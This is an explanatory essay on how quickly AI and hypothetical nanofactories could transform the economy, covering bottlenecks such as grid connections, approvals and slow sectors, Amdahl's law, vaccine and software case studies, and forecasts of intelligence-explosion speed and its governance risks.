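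If that share keeps rising by four percentage points every eight months, it will reach half of firms in 2031, or around the end of 2029 if it follows a typical S-shaped adoption curve. Electric motors took about 20 years to go from less than 5% of factory power to half, so AI may be spreading considerably faster. But the motor figures measure share of power, while the AI figures count a firm as a user even if only one employee asks a chatbot to shorten an email. The Census figures may also miss use that managers don't know about, and they count a two-person plumbing firm the same as a bank.

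The figures are consistent with both sides' claims about adoption. Individuals started quickly because they needed only a phone or a computer, while most firms have moved more slowly. Neither survey shows whether a firm has reorganised its work around AI or used it to replace one part of the old system, as factories did with their first big motors.

### Data centres with money but no power

Some delays have causes other than a shortage of money or customers. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, by a Financial Times count. Much of this was for AI data centres, which the companies wanted as soon as possible.

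Getting electricity was often the slowest part of opening a new data centre. In northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, the utility Dominion Energy warned in 2024 that large new sites might wait up to seven years for a grid connection. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in 2025. Companies that tried to generate their own electricity found that the main makers of large gas turbines had already sold several years of output.

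Chips were scarce as well. By October 2025 the memory maker SK Hynix had sold everything it expected to produce in 2026. But some chips that companies had bought went unused. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2025 that his biggest problem was a lack of powered buildings to plug chips into. That month Bloomberg reported that two new data centres in Santa Clara, California, stood empty because the local utility couldn't yet supply them with power.

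Opposition from neighbours caused delays too. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a plan to bring a huge data-centre site inside the city limits after residents objected to its use of water and power. The developer then changed the cooling system and pursued the project outside the city.

The quickest builders avoided these queues. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI took 122 days to turn an empty appliance factory in Memphis into a working data centre with 100,000 AI chips, then doubled the number of chips in another 92 days. Instead of waiting for enough grid power, it brought in gas turbines on trailers. xAI ran the turbines before it had an air-pollution permit, claiming an exemption for temporary equipment, and the county approved 15 of them in July 2025. In March 2025 xAI bought a warehouse for its next Memphis site. By September 2026 the research group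 Epoch AI ranked that site as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts.

Seven years is about 20 times as long as 122 days, so a determined company can avoid most of an ordinary delay. Other companies may not be able to do the same, because the number of empty factories near power lines is limited and the wait for gas turbines grew as more companies ordered them. Neighbours who breathed the exhaust also had reason to think the missing permit mattered.

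### When adoption has been fast

American aircraft production in the Second World War is the strongest evidence that a whole industry can change quickly. The United States built about 2,100 military aircraft in 1939 and about 96,000 in 1944, a 45-fold increase, or a doubling about every 11 months. The Army Air Forces also kept up, training more than 190,000 pilots during the war.

The government removed many of the usual obstacles. It promised to buy the aircraft, so nobody had to persuade millions of separate customers. It also paid for many of the factories, and it freed workers and materials by stopping civilian car production in early 1942.

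Even so, Ford began building its bomber plant at Willow Run in the spring of 1941 and completed only 56 bombers by the end of 1942. It had to train and house workers who had never built aircraft, while the military kept changing the bomber's design. By 1944 the plant was producing about one bomber an hour. War made adoption much faster, but building the plant and learning to run it still took several years.

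Peacetime adoption can also be quick if a product fits what people already have. In 2015 only 4% of American households used LED bulbs for most or all of their indoor lighting. By 2020, 47% did. Electric light spread slowly in the 1890s because each house needed wiring and a power supply, but an LED bulb screws into the existing socket. It also pays for itself soon enough that many people replace bulbs that still work.

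Some products let their owners do without shared infrastructure. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, many for homes, farms and factories whose owners were tired of high electricity prices and power cuts. These owners could install panels without waiting for anyone to rebuild the national grid.

A home nanofactory could go further, because a household that downloaded a design would not need a manufacturer, a lorry or a shop. 3D printing offers a small example. In March 2020, the Czech company Prusa Research designed a printable face shield, and within three days it had the health ministry's approval and was mass-producing them. It published the files, and people in many countries began printing their own. Approval was probably quick because the product was simple and the need was urgent.

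3D printers also give us reason not to expect too much from home fabrication. Good ones have cost only a few hundred dollars for years, but few households own one, because most people seldom want the kind of plastic object it can make. A nanofactory that could make clothes, tools and electronics would be far more useful, but a household that wanted a new bath would still need somewhere to put it and someone to connect the drain.

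### Which delays nanofactories would remove

Waits for equipment would shrink the most. A nanofactory could make a transformer in hours or days instead of 128 weeks, if it had a tested design and enough feedstock and power. Cheap replacements would also give owners less reason to keep inferior equipment until it wore out.

| Cause of delay | What nanofactories would change | What would remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
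| Old equipment still works | Replacement becomes cheap | Disruption while the work goes on |
| Equipment is scarce | Factories make it on demand | Designs, feedstock and power |
| Buildings suit the old product | Robots could rebuild them quickly | Access, and people living inside |
| Users lack skills | Products could be easier to use | Practice, and finding better ways to work |
| Owners don't benefit | A lower price may make agreement easier | Bargaining over access and risk |
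| Law forbids the change | Little directly | Time to change the law or get permission |

Robots and AI could help with several items in the last column, but they are separate technologies from the nanofactory. An AI tutor might take only an afternoon to teach a heating engineer to fit the new system. AI could also draft a planning application in seconds, but approval might still have to wait for a monthly council meeting.

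For many household goods, the remaining delay could be very short. A person can wear a new coat as soon as it is made, and a better lamp needs only a socket. Such products could spread as fast as people heard about them and got access to a nanofactory. Replacing a water system or hospital would take longer, because service has to continue during the change and many people must learn to use the new one.

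The block of flats lies somewhere in between. If the new heating system cost $50 and robots could fit it in a day, the landlord might install it just to please the tenants. A protected façade could still stop him, and so could one tenant who refused to let the robots in.

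## How the stages combine into the speed of a transition

Suppose the landlord's planning application takes three months and the talks with his tenants take two, while the new heating takes a day to make and a day to fit. If he does one step at a time, the job takes five months and two days. If he talks to the tenants and has the equipment made while the council considers the application, only the longest of those three steps counts, and the job takes three months plus a day for fitting.

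In project planning, the critical path is the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another. Here, that is the application and the fitting. Making the equipment in an hour instead of a day would not get the heating installed any sooner. A faster council decision would, but even if it took only a week, the talks with the tenants would then be the longest wait, and the job would still take two months and a day.

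Working in parallel is risky because if the council refuses, the landlord owns equipment he can't use. At today's prices he might sensibly wait for the decision, but if the equipment cost $50, he would risk little by buying it early. Cheap manufacturing can therefore shorten a project even when manufacturing wasn't the slow part, because people can afford to start before they know whether they'll get approval.

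### Amdahl's law

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. Engineers now write his argument as a formula. If a fraction p of a job's original time becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Take a 12-year programme to develop a new machine, in which three years are thinking work. If AI does the thinking 100 times as fast, p is 0.25 and s is 100, so

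S = 1 / (0.75 + 0.0025) ≈ 1.33

The programme still takes about nine years. Infinitely fast thinking would save only another 11 days.

The result changes a great deal if the other nine years shrink too. Suppose they consist of four years of experiments, three of construction and two of approval. The speed-ups below are invented, but they show the pattern:

| Part | Time at first | Speed-up | Time afterwards | Whole programme now takes |
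| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking | 3 years | 100 times | 11 days | 9.0 years |
| Experiments | 4 years | 4 times | 1 year | 6.0 years |
| Construction | 3 years | 10 times | 3.6 months | 3.3 years |
| Approval | 2 years | 2 times | 1 year | 2.3 years |

Halving the two-year approval time saves one year, whether or not the other stages have sped up. That year is a twelfth of the original programme, but nearly a third of the programme once everything else is faster. A government that saw little reason to speed up approval before might then see a much better one.

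Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, but better thinking could change that amount. If the machine's designers found a way to skip half the experiments, the nine-year programme would take seven years, even if no experiment ran faster. The amount of work could also grow. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson objected that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. A company that could do a hundred times as much thinking might do the same, and get a much better machine after the same nine years.

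### A vaccine designed in two days

The COVID-19 vaccines are a real case in which design took almost no time. These are the main dates for Moderna's:

| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since the genome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 January | Scientists in China publish the virus's genome | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settle the vaccine's sequence | 2 |
| 16 March | The first volunteer gets an injection | 65 |
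| 27 July | A trial with about 30,000 people begins | 198 |
| 16 November | The trial gives its first results | 310 |
| 18 December | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises emergency use | 342 |

Instant design would have brought the authorisation forward by two days. Those two days understate how long design took, because researchers had done much of it before the virus existed, in the years they spent learning how to deliver RNA into cells and how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the right shape.

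The speed of the large trial depended on how fast the epidemic spread. Its first results came after 95 participants had fallen ill, 90 of whom had received the placebo. No amount of extra intelligence at the company could have sped up those infections. Deliberately infecting volunteers could have, but researchers disagreed about whether that was ethical for a disease with no reliable treatment.

Even so, 342 days was much faster than the previous record, set by the mumps vaccine, which took about four years in the 1960s. Much of the time saved came from working in parallel. Companies made doses while the trials were still running, and governments agreed in advance to pay for many of them, even though the doses would have been wasted if the trials had failed.

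Scheduling caused some of the remaining delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a key FDA meeting on the similar Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine was held almost a month after the trial results. They suggest that one cause may have been a rule requiring the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

Getting the vaccine to people took longer than inventing and testing it. By the end of December 2020, the US government had sent out about 12 million doses, but health workers had given only about 2.8 million of them. About half of the world's people had received a first dose by the end of October 2021, about 21 months after the vaccine's two-day design. By the end of that year, the world had used about nine billion doses, yet fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received one. A nanofactory that could make vaccines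 would have helped those countries most, since they were waiting for supplies. It would have helped Americans much less in December 2020, when most of the delivered doses were still in freezers.

### Seventeen times as much code

Software needs no clinical trials or construction, so AI might speed up the finished product as much as it speeds up the coding. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

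The developers eventually had three kinds of AI help. One suggests code as they type, another works alongside them, and the newest takes a task away and does it alone. With all three, their activity rose by these factors:

| Measure | Increase |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Requests to merge changes into a project | 2.5 times |
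| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases to users | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% (a factor of 2.8) and releases by 30% (a factor of 1.3). The gain is smaller for measures closer to a finished product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work between writing code and releasing it, such as checking the code and deciding what to launch.

They estimate how well extra AI output can make up for a shortage of human effort, and get an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that the two have to come in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. To see what 0.25 implies, suppose that code X and human review H matter equally, so that finished output is

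Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the power of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%, because the reviewers can't keep up.

The study also followed four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any. Either the extra apps aren't very good, or people take time to find them, and it isn't clear from the data which.

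The 30% calls for caution. A count of releases would miss any increase in what each release contains. The figures also leave out the software that companies write for their own use, and developers who chose to adopt AI may differ from those who didn't in ways that matching can't correct for. Most importantly, the figures cover only the first few years of a new tool. Factories that had just installed their first big electric motor also gained little, and their later gains came from reorganising the work. If AI becomes reliable enough to review its own code, a different step will be the weakest link.

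### Three estimates of the whole transition

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. She imagines a vast population of superhuman AI agents that invent things and build even more powerful successors. She thinks that a year or two into this process, they would probably develop "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology". In an interview with Robert Wiblin, she took a longer view and saw a "pretty good chance" that by 2050 the world will have seen something like 10,000 years of progress.

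The year or two she describes starts once the superhuman population exists and ends once the technology exists. Of the four events that people call "arrival", she is talking about the first or perhaps the second. Even if she is right, the world could still need years to build the factories and put their products to use.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in more detail for a slower pace, in which AI drives a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. This period would begin soon after AI systems do as much research as all human researchers put together.

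They start from the long-run pattern that research effort grows by about 4% a year while technology improves at a steady rate. Progress does not speed up in proportion to effort, because researchers duplicate one another's work. In their model, tenfold progress needs about 21.5 times as much effort at once. Ideas also get harder to find, so effort would then have to grow by 40% a year instead of 4% just to keep up the pace. Over ten years this multiplies it by another 29, and

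21.5 × 29 ≈ 620

Research effort would therefore have to rise about 600-fold in a decade, roughly doubling every year. MacAskill and Moorhouse conservatively project that AI would raise it ten-million-fold, which in their model gives more than 300 years of progress in ten years.

Because research also needs laboratories and experiments, they treat research effort as 70% thinking and 30% physical resources. They conclude that a 10,000-fold rise in thinking would be enough, which is still far below the rise they project. But the calculation assumes an elasticity of one between thinking and laboratories, so that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. This assumption matters more than the numbers. With the coding study's elasticity of 0.25 and the same 70:30 split, unlimited thinking would raise research effort by only about 50% until somebody built more laboratories.

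The coding figure is probably too low for a whole decade in which robots might build laboratories and run experiments day and night. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that AI researchers could get more out of each experiment than people do. Still, somebody who thinks research is more like software will get a very different answer from the same inputs. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a harsher model, in which most additional researchers can only wait for experiments. Their ten-million-fold rise then makes progress about 13 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They accept that on these assumptions the case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear".

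Their century of progress is also an average. They say it could come from mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields even if medicine and particle physics made no progress at all. The world could therefore have that century of progress without getting a nanofactory.

Robin Hanson's estimate involves no theory of research. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he looked at how long the human economy has taken to double:

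| Era | Doubling time | Faster than the era before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |

Hanson wrote that if another such change sped up growth by a similar factor, the economy would double every week to a month. His own figures give a slower range, since dividing a 15-year doubling time by 60 and by 250 gives three months and about three weeks. He also wrote that each earlier change finished in less time than the old economy took to double, so the next one would take less than 15 years. If it went like the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear signs, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that.

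Two past changes are very few to extrapolate from, and the growth rate for hunter-gatherers rests on rough guesses about population. Hanson calls it foolish either to be confident that such patterns will continue or to ignore them. Growth has twice settled at a rate that would have seemed absurd before, but the pattern doesn't show what would cause another change. Machines that could replace human labour would affect every part of the economy, but Hanson doubts that nanotechnology could be the cause, because he thinks it would make too small a part of the economy cheaper.

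These three estimates measure how soon particular technologies are invented, how fast research moves in general, and how fast output grows, so they conflict less than they appear to. Binder's doubling time of about a year for an automated version of today's economy also describes output growth, as does Davidson and Hadshar's doubling time of days or weeks for later robots. All of these estimates assume AI that can do nearly any human job.

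80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* divides people who expect such AI into two camps. One expects an explosion in AI's abilities over 3 to 12 months, followed by an accelerating industrial explosion. The other, which includes more economists, expects everything to speed up together over 5 to 20 years. Few people in either camp still think the change could happen overnight, since even AI research needs experiments and long training runs. Without robots, the article adds, more intelligence might eventually stop helping, because everyone would already have the equivalent of 100 PhDs checking every tiny decision.

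### What slow sectors do to the total

Many economists doubt these estimates because some parts of the economy would stay slow. The usual example is a string quartet, which still takes four players just as long to perform as it did in 1800. As some things get cheaper, people spend a growing share of their money on the things that don't, an effect called Baumol's cost disease after the economist William Baumol.

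Suppose a family spends half its income on goods and half on care for an elderly parent, and wants more of both in equal measure. If goods become free, it can spend everything on care and get twice as much. Then it is stuck at twice its old standard of living, however many factories there are. In general, if a share p of spending goes on things that become free, and people want everything in fixed proportions, living standards can rise by a factor of at most

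1 / (1 − p)

which is Amdahl's law with an infinite speed-up. If manufacturing makes up a tenth of the economy, free manufacturing would make people about 11% richer. As Demirer and colleagues summarise the theory, Philippe Aghion, Charles Jones and other economists have reached the same kind of result for AI. If the automated and the remaining tasks need each other, completely automating some of them raises output by only a finite amount.

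A finite amount can still be very large, as Erdil and Besiroglu point out in reply to arguments about bottlenecks. They count anything above 30% a year as explosive growth. Binder's 20-fold rise, spread over ten years, is about 35% growth a year, so an economy could grow explosively for a decade and then run into its slow sectors. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

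The argument about slow sectors is therefore strong if a nanofactory arrives in an otherwise unchanged economy, but much weaker if it arrives with robots that can take over the slow work.

National income would be a poor guide to either case. Falling prices shrink an industry's share of income even as its output rises, as happened to American farming in the twentieth century. Epoch AI notes that full automation could even come with falling growth in measured GDP. Counting houses and solar panels would be a better way to tell whether material abundance had arrived.

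### How hard is the thing itself?

All these estimates leave out how difficult any particular invention is. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that automated AI research would produce far better AI very quickly. But it objects that forecasters then assume enough clever workers would deliver nanotechnology or a Dyson sphere (a vast set of solar collectors around a star) within a few years. An atomic bomb is harder to develop than an axe, whoever does the work, and almost nobody has tried to estimate how hard a nanofactory would be for an AI workforce to develop.

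Epoch AI proposes that some researchers should do this in three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely.
2. State what the AI can do, for example how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what equipment they can move.
3. Estimate how long these workers would need, or what resources.

Researchers would then vary the second step and see how the third changes. Epoch AI found only one public example of this, Binder's estimate of how fast an economy with plenty of robot labour could double its energy supply.

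To show that such exercises can work, Epoch AI cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space, and Arthur C. Clarke, who described communications satellites about 19 years early. It admits that it chose successes and left out failures. An estimate based on human-level AIs could be useful even if nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. If a billion AIs that only matched top human experts could build a nanofactory within a few years, smarter ones surely could too, so the estimate would set an upper limit on the time.

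Cotra's claim could be tested in this way. Suppose that getting from today's tools to a nanofactory takes n rounds of building and testing that have to follow one another, and that each takes at least a time w. If AI does all the design instantly, her two years require

n × w ≤ 2 years

Two years would allow at most 24 rounds of a month each, or about 100 rounds of a week each. Phoenix's 56 doublings begin only after somebody has the first fabricator, and Drexler's route through proteins needs several more generations of materials. Nobody has a good estimate of n or w for either route, so flatly stating that two years is impossible would be as poorly supported as the claim itself. A serious attempt to estimate both numbers would be more useful than further comparisons with fruit flies.

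### The shortest possible round

Feedback might seem a way around this limit, because each round could make the next one faster. Toby Ord, who also proposed the long reflection, studies this possibility for AI that improves AI. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined that computers did the research that makes computers faster. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the second would take one, the third six months, and so on. Since

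2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

there would be infinitely many doublings within four years.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that much depends on how long each round takes, which he calls the generation time. Growth can reach infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. Larger gains in each round can't make up for a generation time that stops shrinking, because if rounds have a minimum length, however short, only finitely many fit into a year, and each adds only a finite amount.

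Suppose each round in Solomonoff's example takes at least three months, because somebody has to make the new chips. The first four doublings still take three years and nine months. Every later round takes three months, so at the end of year four the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, rather than infinitely fast as in the original example. A year later they are 512 times as fast as at the start.

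Ord finds it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software that surrounds it in seconds, but that software accounts for only a small part of its capability, so the gains would soon run out. A better way to train models takes months, and a new method of making chips can take decades. He thinks a plausible explosion would start at the pace of human research, speed up as machines take over and generations get shorter, then grow at a steady but much higher rate, and finally level off.

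A minimum round time rules out infinite growth, but growth can still be fast. The example's sixteenfold growth a year, once rounds reach that minimum, would be far beyond anything in economic history. Ord stresses that even without an explosion, a tenfold speed-up of AI research would bring a decade of progress every year and many of the same dangers.

The same reasoning applies more strictly to factories. A round of software improvement might involve no physical change, but each new generation of molecular tools has to be made and tested. According to 80,000 Hours, the final limit on an industrial explosion is the minimum time needed to build a complete set of solar panels, chip factories and robots, which nobody knows.

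### What changes when a transition speeds up

A head start is worth more when everything grows faster. If two rivals grow at the same rate and one starts six months earlier, the leader's advantage is 2 to the power of six months divided by the doubling time:

| Doubling time | What a six-month lead is worth |
| --- | --- |
| 25 years | 1.4% more |
| 1 year | 41% more |
| 1 month | 64 times as much |
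| 2 weeks | about 8,000 times as much |

A country that is six months behind hardly notices at today's 25 years per doubling, but at two weeks per doubling it would have almost nothing in comparison. Hanson worries about this kind of gap between the first owner of a self-copying factory and everyone else. Ord sees the same danger in AI, where a rival only a few months behind could end up too far behind to catch up.

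The table overstates the advantage in some ways. The laggard might steal or buy the method, and the leader will run into limits on heat, land or materials. If both stop growing at the same ceiling, the laggard gets there only six months after the leader. But the laggard would have to survive those six months, and the leader might already have taken the best sites.

People would also have less time to notice mistakes. It took about five years of records to show that one in eight of DePuy's metal hips needed replacing. A company that released a new hip every month would have released about 60 more models by then, perhaps all with the same fault. Ord has a similar concern that if each AI system is far more capable than the last, society gets no chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful ones do.

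MacAskill and Moorhouse use history to illustrate such a pace. If the events of the last century had happened ten times as fast, starting in 1925, the first test of an atomic bomb would have taken place about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had needed to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

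All of this matters because people would still think, argue and sleep at their old pace while technology sped up. If people sped up as much, the same things would just happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to living through the last century at its normal speed while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. They expect AI advisers to help a good deal, but human brains and fixed schedules would still limit how quickly anyone could act on the advice.

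This is why even a ten-year transition could be too fast. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came into force in 1970, almost 25 years after the first atomic test. In a world moving ten times as fast, an equally prompt treaty would have had to come into force within two and a half years, while governments also faced many other new technologies. Even a deliberate slowdown might not feel slow. In their introduction to a July 2026 podcast, Rodriguez and Cox describe one such plan, under which economic growth would still be "roughly doubling every year" and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

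Governments can prepare some laws and agreements in advance, much as engineers can design ahead. They can't easily prepare for inventions that nobody has thought of, and many of their timetables are fixed. A US senator elected at the start of MacAskill and Moorhouse's decade would see technology change as much in a six-year term as it normally does in 60 years.
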